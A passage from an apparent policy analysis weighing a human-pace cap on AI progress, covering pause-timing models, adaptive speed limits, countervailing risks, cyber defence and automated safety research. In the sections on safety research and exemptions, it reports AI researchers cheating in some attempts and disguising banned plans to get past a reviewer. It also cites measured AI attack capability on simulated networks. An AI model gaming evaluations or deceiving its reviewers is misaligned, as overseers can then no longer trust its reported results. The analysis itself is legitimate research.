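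The AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about when extra time is most useful. The group wants to slow down late in the takeoff, because going too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI could help with the safety research. In Gan's main scenario, extra time is more useful early, because knowledge gained then protects people from every later system. A 12-month pause devoted to safety research cuts the risk by 60 points if it comes at the very start.

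Gan found that the best time for the pause moves to the tenth month if stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. Even then, waiting until that month removes 48 points of risk instead of 45. Starting too late does more harm than starting too early. Near the end of the takeoff, each month of waiting means another month with a very dangerous system, and little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

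Most of the delay from a human-pace cap would come late, since people would fall furthest behind AI when AI worked fastest. This timing fits the AI Futures Project's view better than Gan's. A regulator who shared Gan's view could combine the cap with a large early quota for safety research.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. The company resumes with more of it and moves through the dangerous levels faster, spending less time at each. This result assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one, which supporters of a human-pace cap doubt.

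### Limits that change with the evidence

Waiting can also reduce risk by revealing whether a technology is dangerous. Economists distinguish learning by waiting, in which evidence arrives as time passes, from learning by doing, in which evidence comes from using the technology.

A hypothetical hospital program brings $10 million of benefits a month if it is safe and does $30 million of harm a month if it isn't. It has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and hospitals can't remove it once they have installed it. If all hospitals install it now, their expected gain is $2 million a month, or $24 million over a year. If waiting a month would reveal whether it is safe, they would install it only if it was, and their expected gain over the same year would be $88 million.

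But the danger may show up only when the program is in use. In that case, the hospitals learn nothing by waiting, and they do better to install the program in a tenth of their wards, watch it for a month, and install it everywhere if it proves safe. This brings an expected $82 million over the year.

Economic models of AI adoption support different speeds of adoption depending on the kind of learning they assume. According to Joshua Gans (2025), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) find that society should adopt a new technology gradually when people learn about its risks over time. Gans finds that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. His result applies much better to driverless cars than to an AI catastrophe, which could happen only once.

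*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning at once. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or harmful, and it can't undo a step. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society if the technology succeeds or suffer less if it fails. The regulator doesn't know how much the company has learned or how far the company's interests differ from society's.

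The rule that does best in the worst case is provably an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses its own evidence to work out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go faster. As new evidence arrives, the regulator raises the limit or keeps it the same. In the hospital example with learning by waiting, the regulator would set the limit at zero for a month, then remove it if the program proved safe.

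The rule works because a company has reason to stay below the limit mainly when it expects to learn something that might make it stop. Society suffers at least as much as the company if the technology is harmful, so it also benefits from that caution. Whatever the company knows or wants, society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that, of all the rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. They also say the result still holds if waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe.

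This supports a speed limit, but not one set at human pace. The best limit in the model depends on the evidence of danger, whereas human pace depends on how fast people can work. If the evidence shows that a technology is safe, the best limit may be far above human pace. In the hospital example, three more months of checking after the evidence arrives would cost $24 million and make nobody safer. If the evidence is alarming, the best limit may be zero, and even slow, careful progress would be too fast. Human pace would be about right only where people's checking determines how quickly the evidence arrives, as in a careful review of new code.

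The guarantee's value also depends on the regulator's judgment. A regulator who thinks a dangerous technology is probably safe will set too high a limit, and the theorem shows only that the company won't make the result worse. The model has a single company, so it leaves out rivals who don't slow down.

Some pacing proposals already tie the limit to evidence. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous. Companies that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into safety research or into applying existing AI. The AI Futures Project would start its safety quota at about 5% of computing power and raise it to about 25% once the quota led to progress on safety without doing much to make AI stronger.

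## Risks a cap adds by slowing defence and safety research

In Gan's model of a takeoff, a slower pace raised the risk of catastrophe when safety research achieved little in the extra time. This is a **countervailing risk**, a risk that a safety measure itself creates or makes worse. Such risks count against a cap's benefits, as do the delays to medicine and income.

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out the standard method for weighing such risks in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They compare the fall in the **target risk**, the danger that regulators want to reduce, with the rise in any countervailing risks that the regulation creates. Esty's 1996 review, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, describes their four types of countervailing risk, which differ in whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

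| Type | Kind of harm | Who bears it | Example under an AI cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same people | A cap on AI research also slows work on keeping AI under control, so some of the catastrophe risk returns |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same people | Patients avoid a faulty hospital program, but criminals steal their records while a security fix waits for approval |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different people | A firm that can't install unchecked hospital software at home tries it on patients in a country without a cap |
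| Risk transformation | Different | Different people | A rule that protects office workers from AI mistakes delays a malaria vaccine for children abroad |

Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* compares regulation with medicine, where "iatrogenic" describes harm that treatment causes. One of its examples is the car airbag. By early 1997, driver-side airbags had saved about 1,500 Americans and killed 19, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 and killed 32 children. Wiener would weigh the deaths against the lives saved and choose the rule with the largest net reduction in risk. He would also look for designs that reduce both crash deaths and airbag deaths, such as an airbag that adjusts to a small passenger.

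Wiener also warns against overstating side effects. He thinks risk regulation has almost certainly done more good than harm overall, and that people exaggerate some of the trade-offs on his own list. Anyone who identifies a danger that an AI cap would add still has to estimate its size.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Economists have measured one countervailing risk in detail. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and two more by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data, including demand, weather and fuel prices, to predict each German power plant's output with and without the closures.

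The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. The additional air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, a loss that Jarvis and colleagues valued at $8.7 billion. Higher running costs and damage from carbon emissions brought the total to about $12 billion a year. The closures also reduced the risks from accidents and nuclear waste, but Jarvis and colleagues valued that benefit at only $0.2 billion a year. If accidents and waste cost about ten times as much per unit of nuclear electricity as most studies find, the benefit would be $2 billion.

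The number of deaths is less certain than the conclusion. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead, they estimated a cost of $4.3 billion a year, which corresponds to about 540 deaths. That method counts only people who live within 20 kilometres of a plant. *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the study, gives a lower total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

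Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. They assumed that without the phase-out the last reactors would have closed in 2032 instead of 2022, so it would reduce nuclear output over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032, at a total loss of $250 billion. An accident as bad as Fukushima might cost $750 billion, so the closures would break even only if they prevented a 33% chance of one. A study they cite estimates a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years among all the world's reactors, of which Germany had less than 4%. That implies a chance of at most 0.4 to 1% in Germany over the 21 years.

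This result wouldn't carry over to an AI cap with the same cost, because avoiding the accident would be worth so much more. If the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, as simple multiplication suggests, cutting the risk of losing them all by about 0.007 percentage points would justify a $250 billion loss. But regulators would still need to ask what people will use in place of the thing they restrict. In Germany, for example, coal plants were ready to meet the demand, even though officials hadn't chosen coal.

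Graham and Wiener explain why regulators overlook such effects. The people who bear the new risk may be scattered or outside the regulator's responsibilities. Large, recent and visible dangers get more attention than slow ones. Esty notes that legislators also write laws that deal with one danger at a time, which leads officials to disregard the others. In Germany, it was rarely possible to prove that air pollution had killed a particular person, and in a 2015 survey more than 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. An agency responsible only for AI accidents would likewise have little reason to count thefts that a faster security fix would have prevented.

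### Cyber defence

A cap would be most dangerous where attackers ignore it. Criminals and hostile governments can use AI to find flaws in software and break in, while a company under the cap has to wait for people to check its fixes. Suppose an AI system finds 200 flaws in a hospital network overnight and writes a fix for each. If staff can check five fixes a day, the last one goes in after 40 working days, but an attacker with a similar system could find the same flaws on the first night.

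The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete on their own. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since far exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI doesn't yet know whether they mark a faster trend.

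Researchers have also tested models on simulated company networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one such network in six of ten attempts, and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. These tests start with the attacker already inside the network, so they don't measure how easily a model could break in.

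Attackers can't always use the strongest models, because the companies that make them can refuse dangerous requests. But anyone can run an open-weight model, whose makers publish the numbers it learned in training, and it would stay available under a later cap. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leaders in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a defender with a leading model can handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as an attacker with an open-weight one. A cap that kept defenders from using new models for three months would cut their lead to between three and seven months, and a ten-month wait would eliminate it.

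Checking security fixes still has value, because a bad fix can do as much harm as a break-in. Suppose a fix has a 1% chance of crashing a hospital's booking system, and each day without it brings a 0.1% chance of an equally harmful break-in. A three-week check that caught every bad fix would avoid the 1% risk but add a risk of about 2.1% of a break-in. The check would be worthwhile only if the daily risk were below about 0.05% or staff could finish within ten days. A cap that imposed the same wait on every change would therefore do the most harm where attacks are frequent and fixes are easy to undo.

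### Safety research

A cap could also slow the research that makes AI safer, and AI may soon do much of that research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI systems can correct bad behaviour in other AI systems. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of the user, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Public tests already existed for these behaviours, so a program could score each attempted fix without human judgement.

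For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Another copy checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and the copy that had proposed the method then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and rejected it if it had become significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The copies shared their results and tried again.

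The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures in a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed remedies for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the AI researchers from a human idea didn't improve their results.

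Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. The difference in cost is easier to interpret. A human researcher cost $150 an hour and an AI one about $4 in computing fees, so running five AI researchers for 48 hours would cost about $960.

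A strict cap would remove most of that advantage. If a person had to spend an hour checking each of the 150 attempts, the checks would take nearly four working weeks and cost $22,500. But training a small model on an isolated chip affects nobody outside the laboratory, so under a sensible definition of "consequential" the AI could run all 150 attempts at machine speed. A person would check only the method the company wanted to use in a real product.

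Safety research is harder to separate from other AI research when an AI works on its own successor. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations that tried to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. A cap on AI research might restrict this sort of work, although its purpose here was safety.

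The study has important limits. The remedies worked on failures that people had already identified and could measure, and the study didn't test whether the gains last after a model gets much more training on other tasks. Some dangerous failures may appear only during work that takes days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive, so Chen and colleagues worry that safety could improve more slowly than AI's other abilities. The AI researchers also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, though none of the reported methods came from cheating.

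In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that the hardest part of safety research, the final judgement that the next AI system is safe to use, is unlike these ten tasks. Nobody can test this directly by giving a dangerous system the chance to do harm. Researchers have to infer it from indirect evidence, which people often misjudge, and later experiments may come too late to correct their mistakes.

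Large amounts of AI-generated evidence can make such a judgement look stronger than it is. Suppose three studies find a system safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a hidden flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 10% if copies of the same AI ran all three studies and share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues add that training AI on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. These problems can arise even if the AI does not deliberately sabotage the work.

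Their argument only partly supports slow human review of the overall judgement, since they doubt that people judge such evidence well either. Slowing safety research would therefore probably do a lot of harm where failures can be measured, but the harm to the overall judgement is unclear, so a cap should treat the two differently.

The effect of a cap also depends on how much it slows safety research relative to other work. In Gan's model, the hazard halves with every eight months of ordinary safety research. Suppose a stronger AI system takes a year to develop at full pace and 18 months under the cap. If safety research continues at its old speed, the hazard at the end is 21% of what it would have been without any research, compared with 35% at full pace. If the cap slows safety research by the same factor as everything else, the figure stays at 35%, and people are exposed to the existing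 systems for six more months. Such a cap could reduce risk only if people caught faults during their checks.

### Pandemic defence

AI can help people make dangerous viruses as well as defend against them. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus from scratch with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing instructions is only part of making a virus, but a cap that delayed such systems could reduce the danger somewhat. It would do little about the open-weight models people already have.

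The harm to defence depends on which step the cap slows. With Covid-19, trials, production and review took most of the time before the first vaccine, so a few more days to check an AI's vaccine design would have mattered little. Delays in detection matter more because infections multiply while people wait. If cases double every three days, noticing an outbreak a week late means about five times as many cases when the response begins. An AI that searches sewage samples for unfamiliar viruses should be able to raise an alarm at machine speed, even if people then decide whether to close an airport.

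Nobody has yet measured how much AI speeds up either step in a real outbreak, so an analyst can estimate how many days a cap adds but can only guess how many more people would die because of the delay.

### Rivals who do not slow down

If only some developers obey a cap, less careful developers may overtake them. Grace describes the worry that calls to slow down would mainly affect careful American companies, leaving reckless developers and other countries to build dangerous AI first.

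A simple model gives the size of this effect. Let *f* be the chance of catastrophe if the leading developer builds the dangerous system at full pace, *c* the chance if it does so under the cap, and *v* the chance if a rival builds it first. If the cap gives the rival a probability *q* of getting there first, and the rival would have had no chance otherwise, then

*risk under the cap = (1 − q) × c + q × v*

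and the cap lowers the risk only if

*q < (f − c)/(v − c)*

If the cap cuts the leader's risk from 10% to 6% and the rival's risk is 15%, it lowers the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of winning is below 44%. If the rival's risk is 30%, that chance must be below 17%. If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader was at full pace, the cap can't raise the risk in this model, whoever wins.

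The value of *q* depends on the leader's head start. If a cap makes research take 1.5 times as long, and a rival nine months behind ignores it, the leader stays ahead only if the dangerous system is less than 18 months of full-pace work away when the cap begins. If the system is a year away, the leader builds it after 18 months and the rival after 21. If it is two years away, the leader needs 36 months and the rival only 33.

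The 2026 models of an AI race account for rivals differently. Gan's 12-month limit on delay reflects the time a rival would need to catch up. By Lifland's figures, American regulation alone still reduces the risk of takeover, but a verified slowdown that includes China reduces it by more than twice as much.

Rivals may also respond to a cap by speeding up, because they can now win, or by holding back, because others have. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and cloning might make them more competitive. She also doubts that anyone has reason to rush to build a system that would destroy its makers, as long as they understand that it would. That condition is hard to meet, because developers in a race disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic have the least reason to wait.

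### A build-up of unused computing power

A pause on training stronger AI doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. When the pause ends, companies may use all of that accumulated capacity at once. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that the resulting leap could be more dangerous than steady progress, and that people would have had less practice living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, a pause could last until ordinary computers are powerful enough to run dangerous AI, which no government could then control.

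Suppose computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and progress is proportional to the computing power in use. After a 12-month pause, companies have four times as much computing power, so they make the progress they would have made during the pause in less than five months. The pause delays that progress by about five months instead of twelve, and society has less than half the time to adjust to each new system.

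In Gan's model, by contrast, the build-up makes a pause slightly safer, but only on the assumption that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one. Supporters of a human-pace cap doubt this assumption, so they should worry about the build-up more than Gan does.

While a cap lasts, it prevents a sudden jump in the pace of change, because people still have to check each step no matter how many chips sit idle. The danger arises if a government abruptly abolishes the cap or a company evades it. Raising the cap in stages, with testing between them, would bring the idle chips into use gradually.

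### Other ways a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways that a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Besides the risks from rivals and unused capacity, several concern the rule's design and enforcement. Officials might fill it with paperwork that slows useful products without addressing the real dangers. An exemption for national security might move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Countries might secretly break an international agreement, or come into conflict when one accuses another of cheating. Enforcement might need so much surveillance that governments become more authoritarian.

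A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one that they need. A temporary pause may become permanent, so that the benefits of better AI never arrive. During any pause, people remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI and to others, such as pandemics, that better AI might reduce.

The remaining items on the list are political. If people ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, they may dismiss the next warning. A recession could make countries more hostile to one another. Campaigning could alert governments to AI's strategic value, turn some supporters violent, or unite AI companies against the researchers who study the risks.

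An analyst can't simply add up the 14 items, because Bostrom gives no probabilities and some of the outcomes exclude each other. For example, a pause that governments don't adopt can't become permanent. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research as a compromise. Some items are weaker objections to a human-pace cap than to a full pause, because a cap lets the economy keep growing and gives people less reason to demand its end. The item on paperwork is a stronger objection to a cap, since the rule's main requirement is human approval of each consequential step.

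### Exempting defence and safety work

The obvious remedy is to exempt work that protects people. Governments would let security fixes, disease detection and safety research run faster than other work, or pay to develop them first. Bostrom introduced the wider idea in 2002 as **differential technological development**, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called for "defensive acceleration", which favours technologies that make defence easier than attack.

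Many technologies can be used for both defence and attack. A program that finds flaws so that a hospital can fix them can find the same flaws for a thief. Similarly, if somebody replaced the test for deception in the study by Chen and colleagues with a test of programming skill, the same arrangement of AI researchers would be trying to make AI more capable.

Exemptions also give companies a reason to relabel their work. A laboratory could describe almost any improvement in its AI as a gain in reliability, which is a safety goal. The AI researchers tried this in eight of the 39 cheating cases, disguising a banned plan to get it past the reviewer, for example by planning to present copied test material as a general pattern. A human regulator would have to catch the same trick from people with more money at stake. If companies published the safety research they do under a quota, as the AI Futures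 Project proposes, relabelling would be less profitable.

Restricting dangerous abilities to trusted users also shuts out many defenders. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking ability and said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The general release refuses advanced cyber requests, so a small hospital's security staff can't use those abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access. But if open-weight models still trail leading models by 6 to 10 months, attackers will get something similar in about that time, and each month of restricted access leaves defenders outside the group less time to prepare.

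Regulators could reduce these problems by basing the exemption on conditions an inspector can check rather than on the company's stated purpose. A security team could use AI at full speed on systems its employer runs, and install fixes automatically if it could reverse them within minutes. Safety researchers could run experiments at full speed on isolated computers if they published their methods and used tests the AI never sees. An AI could issue an outbreak warning immediately but would have to wait for a person before acting on it. Each condition would exclude some useful work. Security researchers often find flaws in other people's products, for instance, and publishing a safety method may help someone get around it.

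### Entering the added risks in the ledger

Suppose a cap lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone from 10% to 9%, but also slows disease detection, which raises the chance of an equally deadly pandemic from 1% to 1.3%. The net reduction in risk is 0.7 percentage points instead of 1. At $10 million per statistical life, this reduction is worth $70,000 per person instead of $100,000, so the cap is worthwhile only if the delayed medicine and income cost no more than $70,000 per person.

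The next table shows how an exemption for pandemic defence might change the result, first if it works as planned and then if companies abuse it. The figures are illustrative.

| Rule | AI risk removed, points | Pandemic risk added, points | Net reduction, points | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap without an exemption | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | $70,000 |
| Cap with an exemption that works | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | $90,000 |
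| Cap with an exemption that companies abuse | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | $60,000 |

The exemption removes 0.2 points of pandemic risk, so it is worth having only if its abuse adds less than 0.2 points of AI risk. This applies Wiener's rule to the design of the cap.

An analyst can subtract one change in percentage points from the other only when both events would kill the same share of people. Otherwise, the analyst first has to multiply each change in probability by the share who would die. For example, if the probability of a pandemic that killed 1% of people rose by 0.3 points, each person's risk of death would rise by 0.003 points, and the net value would stay close to $100,000. Losses without deaths, such as stolen money, need a separate entry in dollars.

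Analysts need to avoid double counting risk offsets. If an estimate of the 1-point fall in AI risk already allows for slower safety research or for rivals who overtake, subtracting those effects again would make the cap look worse than it is. Analysts also need to apply the same standard of evidence to both estimates. Treating the 1-point fall as speculation and the 0.3-point added risk as fact would bias the result against the cap, and the reverse would bias it in the cap's favour. If the target risk might fall by 0 to 2 points and the added risk might be 0.1 to 0.9 points, the net effect ranges from a 0.9-point increase in risk to a 1.9-point reduction.

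## How long to wait: models that set deaths from delay against catastrophe risk

A cap also needs an end date. Several models calculate how long to wait by comparing the deaths during the delay with the reduction in catastrophe risk. The most detailed is in Bostrom's 2026 working paper, which also lists the ways a pause can backfire.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

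The average person alive today, he assumes, has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *P* as the probability of failure, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

*(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, or P < 97%*

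If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. His calculation compares launching immediately with never launching, and leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower. The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, which assumes a constant death rate and isn't a forecast of what medicine will achieve. If superintelligence added only ten years of life, the gain implied by the most optimistic case for a compressed century of biology, the threshold would be 20%.

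### The rule for waiting one more year

To allow for waiting, Bostrom lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Call the yearly death rate before a successful launch *m₀* (1/40, or 2.5%) and the rate afterwards *m₁* (1/1,400, or 0.07%). If people launch after *t* years, their expected remaining life is

*E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁*

The first term is the time people live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. Waiting longer pays as long as *E* is still rising. Taking the derivative and multiplying by *m₁* gives the waiting rule:

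*keep waiting while m₁ − P′ > m₀(1 − P)*

Here *P′* is the yearly change in the risk. It is negative when the risk is falling, so −*P′* is the size of the fall.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Someone who waits a year gains that year of life, but has a 2.5% chance of dying during it and missing an 80% chance of 1,400 more years. The expected loss is 28 years, or 27 after counting the year gained. Each percentage point by which the risk falls adds 14 expected years, so the risk has to fall by at least 1.93 points during the year, or 9.6% of its initial level, to make up for the delay.

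Bostrom's appendix gives the same answer. If the risk starts at *P₀* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best wait is

*(1/r) × ln[P₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

With *P₀* at 20%, this is zero when *r* is 9.6% a year. A continuous rate of 9.6% lowers the risk by 9.2% over a full year, so a risk that falls by 10% a year should justify a short wait. In his table it justifies about eight months, while a fall of 1% a year justifies none. (One entry in the table looks like a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but the formula gives 31.)

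As the risk gets smaller, the same percentage fall removes fewer percentage points, so at some level waiting stops being worthwhile. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is 18.6%, whatever the starting risk. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, followed by a launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone. If the risk halves every year, the best wait from the same start is only 3.9 years, and the risk at launch is 3.4%. The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but not hopeless.

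The rule favours launching early because the model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.78% of 8 billion people. The real rate is lower because most people die old and most people alive now aren't old yet. At the real rate, a 20% risk of catastrophe has to fall by only 0.55 points in the next year to make waiting worthwhile. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months. Accounting for ageing would shorten the 11 years somewhat, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they get older.

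### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three refinements, one after another. The next table shows how they change the best wait.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | Discounting at 3% | Also, life after success is twice as good | Also, people are risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 8 months | None | 4 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
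| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch lie far in the future. At 3% a year, those years count as 33, and the 40 years people expect without a launch count as 18. Success then makes life 1.8 times as valuable instead of 35 times, and the highest catastrophe risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. A high discount rate usually weakens the case for a cap, but it strengthens the case here because Bostrom's model leaves out future generations and the distant benefits come from launching.

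If life after success is also better, people have a reason to hurry. That reason has a limit, because they must survive the launch to benefit. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is preferable at any risk above 34%, even if life after success would be a million times better.

The last refinement adds risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom uses a formula from studies of how people value added years, in which doubling a lifetime makes it about 1.67 times as good. An even chance of 1.67 or nothing is worth less to a person than the 1 they already have. Risk aversion lengthens most of the waits, but usually by less than a couple of years.

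All these waits depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. In the table, if the risk falls by 1% a year, a person who puts it at 50% should launch at once, wait four years or wait 29 years, depending on which refinements the model includes.

### Fast to the harbour, then a short pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once a superintelligent system exists, followed by diminishing returns. Before then, researchers can only study weaker systems. Afterward, they can test the system itself and perhaps use it to help with the work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

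In that scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each of these pauses ends just as progress slows. The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the work that leads to the system. Suppose the system is ten years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk. The best plan in the model is to build the system immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan fits the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is most useful late, but conflicts with Gan's main scenario, which favours an early pause. The burst of progress is Bostrom's assumption, and without it there is much less reason to build the system quickly.

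Testing the system during a pause can work better than fixing the pause's length in advance. In another version of the model, the developers don't know whether the starting risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk therefore passes four times out of five, so the test mostly exposes very dangerous systems. In the scenario above, testing still lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%, while raising the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years. In a scenario with faster safety progress in the later years, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. As with Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, the best policy responds to evidence instead of following a fixed schedule.

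How long a pause can last depends on who does the pausing. Bostrom likes a pause in which the leading developer gives up its lead, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, shorter than most of the waits in his tables. A government or an international agreement could enforce a longer pause, but with a greater danger that it would last too long.

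### Growth against extinction

Before his paper on safety spending, Charles Jones modelled a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner maximising total welfare chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year. The best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

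A simple example shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and growth stops when the planner switches it off. A year of life at today's consumption is assumed to be worth six times what a person consumes in it. The planner should stop when another year of growth is no longer worth a 1% chance of extinction.

- If every doubling of consumption brings the same gain in welfare, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People become 55 times as rich, and the chance of extinction adds up to 33%.
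- If every doubling brings half the gain of the previous one, the planner runs it for 4.5 years. People become 57% richer, and the chance of extinction is 4.4%.

In the second case, unlimited riches would raise the value of a year of life only from six to seven, which would justify a one-off risk of at most 14%. Extra years of life don't lose value in this way, because each one adds a full six units of welfare. Doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%, even for people who care little about becoming richer. In Jones's model, too, the planner accepts a much higher total risk if the AI also lowers death rates. Medicine is therefore the strongest reason to hurry, and a cap that delayed consumer products but let medical research run quickly would give up much less than one that slowed both.

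Houlden (2024) extended the model to include growth without AI and safety gains from a pause or from research spending. Growth without AI reduces the loss from waiting. At an ordinary 2% a year, people would become 57% richer in 23 years, so in the second case above the AI only brings the same wealth 18 years sooner. Safety gains can raise the total risk, because the planner runs the AI for longer. If a pause halved the yearly chance of extinction in that case, the planner would run the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total chance of extinction would rise from 4.4% to 5.3%. The pause would still be worthwhile despite the higher total risk, because people would end up three times as rich as today.

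### Whose lives count

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers the survival of humanity instead of individual lifespans. Waiting exposes humanity to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which superintelligence could help prevent. If those dangers bring a chance *s* of extinction each year, waiting pays while

*−P′ > s(1 − P)*

This is Bostrom's rule with the extinction of humanity in place of a person's death, and with no danger left after success. The required fall in risk is much smaller, because humanity is much less likely to go extinct in a given year than a person is to die. The next table applies both rules to a 20% risk. The 0.1% figure for extinction from other causes is illustrative.

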